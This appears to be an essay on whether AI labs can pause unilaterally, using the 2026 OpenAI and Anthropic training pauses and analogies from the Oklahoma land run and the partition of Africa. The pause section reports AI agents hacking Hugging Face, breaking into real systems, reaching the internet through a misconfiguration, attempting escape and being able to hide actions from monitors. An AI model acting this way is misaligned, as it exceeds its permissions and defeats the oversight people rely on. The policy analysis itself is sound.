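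### A promise that depends on being ahead

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. It had committed to stop developing and releasing models if they were about to reach a new level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this with a conditional promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not happened yet.

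| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
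| At least one competitor is close and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the cases the first two leave out, but it may be the most likely situation in a close race. A single careless company near the front releases Anthropic from its promise, and would release every other company that had adopted the same policy. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

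The promise in the first row commits Anthropic to only a limited pause, because its lead shrinks while it waits. If Anthropic were six months ahead and considered a lead of less than three months insignificant, it would wait for three months at most.

Someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change defended it in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so it was never as binding as many people thought. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it should. The revision therefore removed an obligation but left Anthropic the option to pause, which a rival can rely on much less when deciding whether it is safe to wait.

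### What the companies stopped

Most of the paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The dates of OpenAI's second pause come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

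| | OpenAI, announced 18 August | Anthropic, announced 31 August | OpenAI, from about 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and a coming model, Astra, showed signs of critical hacking ability | Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some security tests | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models |
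| Length | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Several weeks, with some parts still on hold on 31 August | 11 days |
| Condition for resuming | Better isolation and monitoring, and stronger evidence that models behave as intended | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, and human review of some training tasks | Repairs to flaws that agents had found while trying to escape, and tighter limits on internet access |

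None of these pauses stopped a whole company. During its August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It probably lost less than two weeks of progress, since its researchers could prepare for the restart. Soviet weapons scientists had similarly prepared to resume testing during the test moratorium.

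OpenAI nevertheless reported "great cost and delays". Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company that trains its models on more than 100,000 specialised chips. The new safeguards may cost more over time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. The monitoring continues after the pause ends, so a rival that skipped it could do more with the same chips.

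Anthropic had already slowed down in the spring, before the incidents. It froze changes to its main reinforcement learning tasks for about a month in April, because staff were adding new ones faster than they could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in over 10 per cent of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It did this without asking competitors to do the same.

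### Whether rivals waited too

Four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if its safeguards were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. The two pauses probably overlapped, but neither company had made its pause conditional on the other's, and Anthropic's could not reassure OpenAI while OpenAI did not know about it.

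It is hard to tell whether anyone gained. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Beatrice Nolan of Fortune describes both companies as trying to look careful without slowing enough to lose customers to a better model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run, which was for later versions of the model. A two-week pause uses up less than a sixth of a three-month lead, and its effect on sales might be too small to notice.

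The companies also had selfish reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Both companies were preparing to go public, and another break-in could have put off investors. For a few weeks, pausing alone may have been better for each company than carrying on, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether either would accept a real loss. A pause for moral reflection would offer fewer of these benefits, because the companies would not be fixing something that had just gone wrong.

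Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Verification was still incomplete in October. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not checked the fixes. A competitor would have had even less evidence that the weaknesses were fixed.

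### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories feared that AI would soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development deliberately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they were asking for the ability to slow development, not for a pause.

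Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the letter fits an assurance game just as well. Rivals in either game have a reason to ask a government to slow them all down. Telling the games apart requires seeing whether a company still races when it is confident that the others have stopped, and no company could be confident of that in 2026.

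The signatories also disagreed about how much slowing they wanted. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that humanity had to slow the race to survive. Amodei, who signed the same letter, later rejected a pause.

### "An extra year or two"

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his main reasons were that AI was beginning to help build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable system might do. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

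Companies could gain that time without stopping. If critical abilities were two years away at the current pace, slowing to two thirds of that pace would delay them by a year. But a company that slowed down alone would reach them a year after a rival that had not, just as if it had stopped for a year. If leads are only a few months long, as Bostrom estimates, no company could do this alone without falling behind.

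Amodei therefore proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, so they could check whether it was following its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with the rest of the world, including authoritarian states.

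Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The step Altman accepted is also the least disruptive, because evaluators can work inside a company without slowing it down. The evaluators could still be useful later, since an agreement to slow down would need someone to confirm that each company was complying.

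The second step needs help from governments. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration already had a voluntary process for reviewing models, and OpenAI had told it in August about the delay to Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but neither of these required a company to wait.

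China was an obstacle to the third step. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported limits on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. This applies the reasoning of Anthropic's February policy to countries, with the leader slowing down only while it stays ahead. Chip restrictions could extend the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown. But they also give China a reason to distrust the proposal, which may make it less willing to join. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

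### The argument after the pauses

On 30 November, Amodei published a second part to his essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better successors, which then build even better ones. A national speed limit would remove much of the disadvantage an American company faces if it slows down alone, but it would not bind companies in China.

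Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expected great benefits from the technology, and he thought it was possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The first two reasons are not about safety, so they would still count against a pause after engineers had learned to control AI, which is when the long reflection would begin.

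Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, disagrees with him about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the United States probably could not slow down long enough without an international agreement.

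Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown, such as the one in the AI 2040 plan. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This unilateral pause would give up part of the American lead but keep the rest in case the offer failed. In 1946, Baruch's aide Lindsay thought a similar gesture would not persuade the Soviet government to accept inspection. Lifland's plan could fail for the same reason, but the United States would learn whether China was willing to wait while it still had a lead over China.

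## The Oklahoma land run of 1889

At noon on 22 April 1889, the United States government opened nearly two million acres of what is now Oklahoma and let the first person to reach each farm claim it. A settler who waited two weeks to claim a farm might find it already taken, whereas an AI company that pauses for two weeks can still build what its rivals have built. Economists have used this and similar races to study how much of a resource's value people destroy while competing to own it.

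### The land and the race

In 1830 Congress passed a law to move Native Americans west of the Mississippi River, often by force. Several tribes from the Southeast ended up in what is now Oklahoma, where other tribes already lived. Maguire and Wiederholt (2018), in *1889 Oklahoma Land Run*, recount that a treaty after the Civil War took more land from the tribes and set aside about two million acres in the middle for other tribes. This area became known as the Unassigned Lands, and white settlers had no right to claim land there.

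Campaigners known as boomers moved in anyway, and soldiers kept removing them. The National Cowboy Museum notes that a railway built through the area in 1887 and 1888 made it easier to reach. The government bought out the tribes' claims, and on 23 March 1889 it announced that part of the land would open to settlers a month later. Each successful claimant could have 160 acres for a small fee, but had to live on the land and improve it for five years before owning it. The Legal Genealogist's *When the Boomers met the Sooners* (2019) quotes the official proclamation, which barred anyone who entered before noon on opening day from ever acquiring rights there.

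Between 50,000 and 100,000 people are said to have waited around the 300-mile border for about 12,000 farms. The true ratio was probably much lower than the four to eight people per farm these figures imply, because many were heading for the new towns, and federal land records suggest that newspapers greatly exaggerated the number racing for farms. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, Guthrie and Oklahoma City together had at least 10,000 residents by sunset.

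Many settlers, known as "sooners", had sneaked in early and taken some of the best plots. Disputes over their claims continued long after the race. Someone on a good plot just after the noon start might have ridden there quickly or been there since the night before. Armed men also took plots from people who had already claimed them.

The settlers were in a coordinated pause until noon on 22 April, with an army to enforce it and a severe penalty for cheating. People could still gain by cheating if they weren't caught and, as in the nuclear test moratorium, by preparing for the end of the pause.

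The race may have attracted unusual people. In the 1890 census of Payne County, part of which opened in the run, Maguire and Wiederholt found that men on their own headed about 22 per cent of households, compared with 2.5 per cent in the rural Midwest ten years earlier. They suggest that these men were readier to take risks. This only loosely fits the worry that a first-come, first-served rule gives control to whoever is most willing to grab it, because single men also had less to move. The families who came had children of about the same ages as those in Midwestern families.

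### Why a race brings settlers too early

Haddock argues in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* that first possession usually makes people take resources too soon, even though it sounds efficient because it gives every plot one clear owner. He adapts the economist Yoram Barzel's 1968 model of the timing of inventions.

In a simplified example, farmers in the East can move to an empty plot in the West. Their labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. The western farm would earn 100 this year, 110 next year and so on, matching the eastern income after ten years and exceeding it from then on. The farmers should therefore wait ten years. But if everyone plans to move in year ten, somebody can get the land by moving in year nine and accepting a small loss. Somebody else can then get it first by moving in year eight. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, this continues until someone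 moves now, because the losses of the first ten years then exactly cancel the later gains. As a result, nobody is better off than if the plot had never existed.

Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, consider a resource whose yearly value grows at a constant rate. Suppose it costs *C* to start a farm, which then yields a rent of *v* a year. The rent grows at a rate *g*, and the interest rate *r* is higher than *g*. By waiting one more year, a settler misses *v* but saves the interest on the cost, *rC*. The best time to settle is therefore when

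*v* = *rC*

A rent that starts at *v* and grows forever is worth *v*/(*r* − *g*) today. In a race, somebody takes the land as soon as this covers the cost of settling, since anyone who held out for a profit would lose it to someone who didn't. Settlement then happens when

*v* = (*r* − *g*)*C*

Rent takes ln(*r*/(*r* − *g*))/*g* years to grow from the second level to the first. If *r* is 5 per cent and *g* is 3 per cent, that is about 30 years. For a farm that costs $1,000 to start, the results are:

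| | Settling at the best time | Settling in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Rent in the first year | $50 | $20 |
| Value of the farm | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Gain after paying the cost | $1,500 | nothing |

Rent dissipation is complete here because anyone can join the race, and people keep joining until no profit is left. In the contest over a second galaxy, two players wasted only half the prize's value. A land race also wastes more when the land's value grows faster. If rent grew at 1 per cent a year, the race would destroy a gain of $250, but at 4 per cent it would destroy $4,000 and bring settlement forward by 40 years. Resources in space could easily resemble the second case, because they are almost useless now and might be worth an enormous amount after transformative AI.

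The race destroys the whole gain only if the racers are equally capable. Suppose one settler can start a farm for $800 and everyone else needs $1,000. The others will come when the rent reaches $20, so this settler can arrive just before them and get a farm worth $1,000 for $800. The settler still arrives about 23 years before the best time to start, but keeps some of the gain. Allen (2020), in *Right on Time*, credits Lueck with this exception. It might matter a lot among rival powers, since one with much better rockets could wait until shortly before the others were ready.

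A race to own a whole resource at least leaves the resource intact. Lueck and Miceli contrast this with cases where people can own only what they take out. Bison, for example, belonged to whoever killed them, so hunters had little reason to leave any for later. A power that claimed a star and left it alone would lose only what it had spent on the race, whereas Hanson's frontier colonists also use up part of what they claim.

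In Oklahoma nobody could legally settle 30 years early, because the government kept the land closed. Settlers instead competed by buying faster horses, camping at the border or hiding in the grass. In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) used records of more than 73,000 homestead claims from five runs and a lottery to test whether the effort to get there first consumed the land's value. People raced faster where the land was better or the racing was easier, as we would expect if it did.

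Allen argues that what people spend on a race depends on the prize and their chance of winning it, not on whether the race lasts six minutes or ten years. If five families have an equal chance of a farm that would bring a profit of $500, each will spend up to $100 trying to get it, and together they spend the full $500. Four of the five get nothing back. According to the Oklahoma Historical Society, the Carroll family left their home in Kansas on 11 April with a wagon, a tent, food, two guns and a map, ran on the 22nd, and failed to get a claim.

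By the same reasoning, an agreement to leave the stars alone for a century would prevent early launches, but if the stars then belonged to whoever took possession first, it might not reduce the waste from racing by much.

### Lotteries, sealed bids and limited titles

The government held four more runs in Oklahoma. It then tried a lottery in 1901, and later a sealed-bid auction, before Oklahoma became a state in 1907. HistoryNet reports that good land had become very scarce by 1901, with only 32 of more than a million acres vacant in the district around Guthrie. The Secretary of the Interior, Ethan Allen Hitchcock, wanted to improve on what he called "the old method of wild scramble".

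In a lottery, entrants gain nothing from a fast horse or from hiding in the grass. The winners keep the profit that racers would have spent on competing. Lotteries can still be wasteful if entering is expensive, because people will pay for a long train journey if their chance of a farm is worth the fare. They work best when entry is cheap and the number of entrants is limited, as it would be if a few dozen governments drew lots for galaxies.

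An auction gives the profit to the seller. Haddock prefers auctions for land because somebody else can use the money that bidders pay, whereas nobody can recover the effort spent on a race. The bidder who knows best what to do with a plot can also outbid the others. But poor people cannot bid much, and in 1889 free land was one of the few ways they could hope to own a farm.

An auction can also take place long before anyone should use the land. In the example with the $1,000 farm, a bidder would pay up to about $330 for the plot at the time when racers would have settled it. Under first possession, people who wait risk losing the land to someone else. A secure title removes that risk, so the auction's winner could leave the plot empty for 30 years. The homestead rules, by contrast, required people to live on the land and farm it at once.

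Haddock also considers taxing away the profit so that nobody has a reason to hurry, but he thinks officials would struggle to set the right tax and might abuse the power. Another possibility is a title that expires, like a patent. If a claim to the $1,000 farm lasted only 50 years, racers would come about 15 years too early instead of 30. Somebody would then have to decide who got the land next, but by then people might know better how to choose. Haddock would reserve expiring titles for things that nobody can describe in advance, such as inventions, because a government cannot auction what it does not know about. The stars and galaxies at stake in a space race are more like land, because astronomers have already found many of them.

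### Whether trade can correct a bad start

A hasty allocation would do less harm if people could correct it later by trading. Allen gives the example of a patent that goes to the inventor George Selden when Henry Ford could make better use of it. Ford can buy it from Selden. According to the Coase theorem, if trading cost nothing, every resource would end up with whoever valued it most, regardless of who got it first.

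In practice, trading takes effort, because people have to find the owners, agree on what they are buying and enforce the deal. Lueck and Miceli cite a study by Anderson and Lueck of farmland on American Indian reservations, which found that dividing the ownership of plots among several people had dramatically reduced the value of what the land produced. If trade could easily correct such problems, somebody would have bought out the other owners. Ordinary farms are probably easier to trade, since the law restricts sales of much reservation land. But an agreement about galaxies would also be hard to enforce, because the parties might be millions of light years apart.

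Haddock thinks courts usually shouldn't correct a bad start either. They should protect a clear title even if the owner got it wastefully, because the waste has already happened and people invest in land only if they expect to keep it. This is sensible for farms, but it also means that a distribution of property can outlast any justification it had.

Perfect trade would move the land to the people who could use it best, but it would not correct who profited from the race. Someone who lost in 1889 could buy a farm from a winner, but the winner would keep the money. A civilisation that reflected for 1,000 years while its rival took the galaxies would be in a similar position. It might have learned how to use the galaxies much better, but it would have to buy them with whatever it had left, and the rival might not want anything it could offer.

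### Why a government might want a race

Some economists, including Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill, have treated homesteading, the policy of giving land to whoever settled on it, as wasteful because it made people rush. Douglas Allen replied in 1991 that the United States wanted this rush because others had claims to western land, including Native tribes, the British and, during the Civil War, the Confederacy. Allen and Leonard develop this argument in their book *Why the Rush?*, concluding that homesteading established American control without military force.

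The $1,000 farm shows when allowing early settlement would make sense. At the time racers settle, waiting until the best date instead would be worth about $330. If the government had to protect the empty plot until the best date, and soldiers cost more than about $21 a year per plot, it would do better to let settlers come early. The value lost in the race is then the cost of holding the territory, and a buyer who left the land empty for 30 years would not help hold it.

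Allen's reply fits the 1889 run poorly, because no foreign power was trying to take central Oklahoma. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, accept that the West was secure by about 1890. Yet 63 per cent of the homesteads they counted in 16 western states came after 1895, and in Oklahoma the share was 84 per cent. They argue that the government now risked losing some of its land in court, because it had taken a great deal from tribes by breaking or ignoring treaties. Settlers made those seizures much harder to reverse, because they built farms and towns and would vote against anyone who tried to remove them.

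In a 1984 case, the Supreme Court acknowledged that when settlers flooded into part of a reservation, the area might in practice stop being one, whatever the law had intended. Allen and Leonard found that late homesteading was concentrated on land where the legal risk was greatest, and that occupation made the loss of land permanent even in some cases where the government was eventually defeated in court. The government achieved this form of lock-in by acting before anyone had determined whether it was entitled to the land.

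A power that doubted whether a long reflection would end in its favour could do the same in space. If it had probes working in a thousand galaxies before the reflection finished, other powers would have to accept them or find a way to remove them.

The American government could choose between runs, lotteries and auctions because nobody was strong enough to take the land from it. Haddock points out that first possession always depends on someone with the power to enforce it, and that the tribes were there first but lacked that power. He adds that if a government can profit by claiming unowned territory, other governments will compete to claim it first, as European powers did in Africa.

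## The partition of Africa, 1881–1914

In the late 1870s, European states controlled about a tenth of Africa, mostly in the far north and south and at trading posts along the coast. By 1914 they controlled about nine tenths, and only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent. The Oklahoma settlers wanted farms they could start working at once, but European governments often claimed land that they had no means of using and that no European had seen. No higher authority could settle their disputes or make them wait, so the partition resembles a race between states for the stars more closely than the land run does.

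### How one claim led to another

For decades, traders, missionaries and colonial agents asked their governments to take more of the interior, but officials in Europe refused because it would be expensive to govern. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, date the change in policy to the early 1880s, when the major powers began to fear that their rivals would shut them out.

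In 1881 France made Tunisia a protectorate, partly to stop Italy from taking it. Tunisia kept its own ruler but gave up control of its foreign affairs. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, after a revolt there seemed to threaten the Suez Canal and the repayment of European loans. France had shared control of Egypt's finances with Britain, and losing its influence there made it more eager to gain land elsewhere. Farther south, exaggerated reports of the Congo's wealth led France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium to compete for the mouth of the river. Leopold was acting for himself rather than for the Belgian state, through an association he controlled.

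Germany had no colonies until 1884, when it declared protectorates over South West Africa, Togo and Cameroon. A British consul came to Cameroon to sign treaties with the rulers there, but he arrived days after the German envoy had signed his.

Paine and colleagues measured how quickly European powers claimed the rest of the continent. In 1887 those powers claimed 56 per cent of the land within 300 kilometres of the coast, but only 22 per cent of the land farther inland. The last column below shows what a power that waited from 1887 would have found.

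| Year | Share of the interior claimed | Share of the land open in 1887 that was still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 22% | 100% |
| 1895 | 58% | 54% |
| 1902 | 90% | 13% |

### Articles 34 and 35

The powers feared that their competing claims could lead to war, so Germany invited the others to a conference in Berlin, which met from November 1884 to February 1885. Fourteen states took part, none of them from south of the Sahara. The treaty they signed, the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* ("The World and Japan" Database), is mostly about trade and shipping on the Congo and the Niger. Only two of its 38 articles set rules for new claims.

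Under Article 34, a power that took land on the African coast or declared a protectorate there had to notify the other signatories so that they could make any claims. Article 35 required a power that occupied part of the coast to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and, where the powers had agreed on it, free trade. This requirement became known as effective occupation. According to the treaty's preamble, the aim was to avoid disputes over new occupations, and a paper for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives also presented the rules as a way to prevent future competition.

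The rules left much unregulated. They applied only to coasts, where Europeans already claimed much of the land. Article 34 explicitly covers protectorates, but Article 35 mentions only regions a power has "occupied", so a government could argue that it had no duty to govern a protectorate. The treaty also set no deadline for establishing authority.

Historians disagree about how much these two articles mattered. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, argues that raising a flag was no longer enough, so governments pushed inland to establish real control and the partition sped up. Paine and colleagues think the conference largely failed to set rules, and that governments signed treaties with African rulers instead. Under a principle called suzerainty, a treaty with a ruler gave a European power a claim to everything that ruler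 governed, including the lands of lesser rulers who owed him allegiance. European officials seldom ran these places. The wording of the articles supports Paine and colleagues, since a rule about coasts could not by itself require anyone to occupy the interior.

Either way, the system rewarded speed. One signature could secure a claim to a whole kingdom, and a rival who arrived later had to show that the ruler who had signed was subordinate to someone else. British agents signed an average of 0.9 treaties a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year between 1884 and 1893.

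The European powers wasted few resources racing each other, because treaties required little money or effort and governments were determined not to fight over Africa. Between 1889 and 1891, Britain settled many of its competing claims with France, Germany and Portugal by negotiation. Africans suffered most of the harm from the race.

### "Pegging out claims"

Lord Rosebery, the British foreign secretary, defended this way of acquiring land in a speech at the Colonial Institute in London on 1 March 1893. According to The Spectator, a London weekly, he joked that he was dealing with twenty frontier disputes over places that were almost never on the map, but he still wanted the empire to grow. The world was "not elastic", he said, so Britain had to think of the future and was "pegging out claims", as miners do. The longer, often-quoted phrase "pegging out claims for the future" comes from a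 press cable of 2 March, printed in Papers Past's *Imperial Federation*. Both reports are summaries, so his exact words are uncertain, but they agree on the mining comparison and his reason for it.

Rosebery was describing anticipatory claims, which a claimant makes to keep a resource from others before it can use the resource itself. The cable reports that he also spoke of his race's aim to mould the world according to "Anglo-Saxon ideas". He wanted the land partly so that British values would shape it, and he took for granted that those values were the right ones. A power that claimed galaxies for the same reason would be assuming that it already knew which values are right, the question that a long reflection is supposed to investigate.

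Leopold's claim to Katanga, in the south of the Congo, shows how valuable such a claim could be. According to *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2011), Leopold took Katanga in exchange for another area he wanted but France insisted on having. He mainly wanted his state to be as large as possible, and no one yet knew what the land contained. It turned out to be the richest province in the Congo. When the British imperialists Cecil Rhodes and Harry Johnston later asked their government to help them get it, an official replied that Leopold's map had won recognition in 1885. Britain respected his border even though it was far stronger than he was.

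The Spectator objected to Rosebery's comparison. Under Australian mining law, a miner had to work his claim or let somebody else "jump" it, and the magazine feared that Britain would annex African kingdoms without governing or improving them.

Enforcing the miners' rule would have discouraged speculative claims. Suppose registering a claim costs 1, and one claim in ten is worth 20 while the rest are worthless. Ten claims then cost 10 and bring in 20 on average, so a government should register as many as it can. If it must also spend 2 on governing each claim before it knows which is valuable, the ten cost 30 and still bring in only 20. In Africa, governments could often hold land by treaty and put off the larger expense until they knew more.

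The same rule would work badly for people who want to reflect before they use anything, because they could keep a galaxy only by starting to exploit it.

### Why governments joined in

Historians have explained the partition by profit, local crises, prestige and fear of exclusion. Hope of profit clearly motivated the trading companies, and governments wanted access to rivers and lakes that could carry trade. But for decades governments had refused the companies' requests to intervene because of the cost. Local crises explain some of the most important moves, such as the occupation of Egypt, but they hardly explain the claims to land where Europeans had no canal, loans or settlers to protect. Prestige may explain part of Leopold's desire for territory and Germany's late entry.

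Fear of exclusion best explains why so many governments changed their minds at about the same time. Rivals had started to take African territory, while the cost of governing it had not suddenly fallen. This fear depended on the hope of profit, but a government only had to think that a region might be valuable and that it would have no later chance to claim it.

If fear was the main motive, the partition began as something close to an assurance game. Most governments would probably have been content to leave the interior alone if they had trusted the others to do the same. Paine and colleagues quote the historian H. L. Wesseling as writing that the Berlin conference explicitly rejected partition. Seventeen years later, the powers had claimed 90 per cent of the interior.

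Restraint was difficult because Leopold wanted territory whatever anyone else did, and because explorers and consuls could sign treaties before their governments had decided on a policy. One ambitious ruler or company could similarly undermine a pause on claiming outer space.

### Whether a power that stood aside lost anything

Six of the fourteen states at the Berlin Conference took no colony in Africa: Austria-Hungary, Denmark, the Netherlands, Russia, Sweden-Norway and the United States. None of them obviously fell behind for lack of one, and several are now among the richest countries in the world. This is only weak evidence that standing aside was harmless, because Russia and the United States had expanded across their own continents and the Netherlands already had a large empire in Asia. But these cases make it hard to believe that an African colony was essential to any country's security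 or wealth.

Historians have no agreed count of how many colonies repaid their cost. The answer depends on whose costs and profits they include, since taxpayers at home often paid for soldiers and subsidies while private companies kept much of the profit. Most of Germany's African colonies still needed subsidies when the First World War began. The Congo made Leopold very rich, through a system of forced labour in which enormous numbers of people died. Many colonies were probably bad investments for the states that held them, while a few were worth a great deal. We would expect this pattern if governments were claiming land before they knew what was there, so poor average returns do not show that claiming it was foolish.

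The General Act also reduced, in principle, the disadvantage of having no colony. It opened the Congo basin, and a zone stretching east to the Indian Ocean, to traders of every nation. It banned trade monopolies there and ruled out import duties for at least twenty years. If this had worked, a country could have traded in central Africa without owning any of it, but Leopold largely defeated the purpose by treating the Congo's rubber and ivory as his state's property. An agreement that guaranteed everyone a share of the resources in space could similarly make it safer to pause, but only if someone could enforce it against whoever got there first.

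A power's losses from standing aside were also temporary. Britain and France divided most of Germany's African territory after the First World War, and by the end of 1966, 40 African countries were independent. A European state that never took a colony therefore missed at most about eighty years of whatever benefits colonies brought. A power that lost a distant galaxy to a rival might never have another chance at it, so the African case probably understates how much a power could lose in space by pausing unilaterally.

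### Borders that outlasted the empires

Most of the colonial borders remained after the empires ended. In 1964 nearly all of Africa's independent governments agreed to keep the borders they had inherited. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou tried to measure the harm done where these borders split an ethnic group's homeland.

The study laid today's borders over a map by the anthropologist George Peter Murdock, which shows where African peoples lived around the time of colonisation. It counted a group as split if at least 10 per cent of its homeland lay in a second country. The Maasai, with 62 per cent of their land in Kenya and 38 per cent in Tanzania, are one example. Of the 825 groups, 229 (about 28 per cent) were split.

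Split groups might already have been unusual before the Europeans came, so Michalopoulos and Papaioannou compared split and unsplit homelands on farmland, minerals, malaria, earlier wars, the slave trade and other features. The split homelands were larger and more likely to contain a lake, but were otherwise similar. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou then compared homelands within the same country, using records of more than 64,000 violent incidents between 1997 and 2013.

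Split homelands had about 57 per cent more incidents, according to *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version. A 2015 working paper put the difference at about 40 per cent, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Armies from neighbouring countries intervened more often in split homelands, and rebels fought the government more often, but riots and fighting between non-government groups were no more common. This pattern fits the explanation Michalopoulos and Papaioannou favour, which is that rebels from a split group can find shelter and weapons among their relatives across the border, and a neighbouring government can use them to weaken a rival. Members of split groups also faced more discrimination from their governments, and had less education and fewer household possessions.

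Paine and colleagues doubt that the borders were as arbitrary as this comparison requires. They compiled case histories of all 107 borders between African territories and found that historical political frontiers, usually those of African states, had directly affected 66. Straight lines were the main feature of only 37 per cent of the borders, whereas Michalopoulos and Papaioannou repeat an estimate of 80 per cent. Paine and colleagues also divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide. A square on the edge of an older African state was more likely to contain a modern border (24 per cent compared with 14), and one inside such a state was less likely to (7 per cent compared with 16).

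If Europeans usually kept established states whole and divided peoples who had no central government, some of the later violence may come from that earlier difference rather than from the border. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked for differences in political institutions and found none that mattered, but Paine and colleagues think Murdock's map of ethnic groups is unsuitable for finding them.

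Haste may also be less to blame than it seems. Any set of borders would have split some groups, and the study compares split homelands with whole ones, not a rushed division with a careful one. The powers claimed territory quickly but took much longer to settle the details, and half of the borders did not reach their final form until 1908 or later. In the 1890s, Germany learned that part of the kingdom of Rwanda lay on the Congo's side of a straight line, and it eventually got the border moved to Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi River. People could still correct a bad division while the claims were provisional, but this became much harder once dozens of governments each had a reason to keep the existing borders.

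### People whom the claimants left out

The partition of Africa was a conquest of inhabited land, which makes it different from claiming empty galaxies. A country that declined to join the conquest gave up nothing it had a right to. For Africans, the best outcome would have been for every European power to stay away from the continent permanently, rather than take turns or divide it more fairly.

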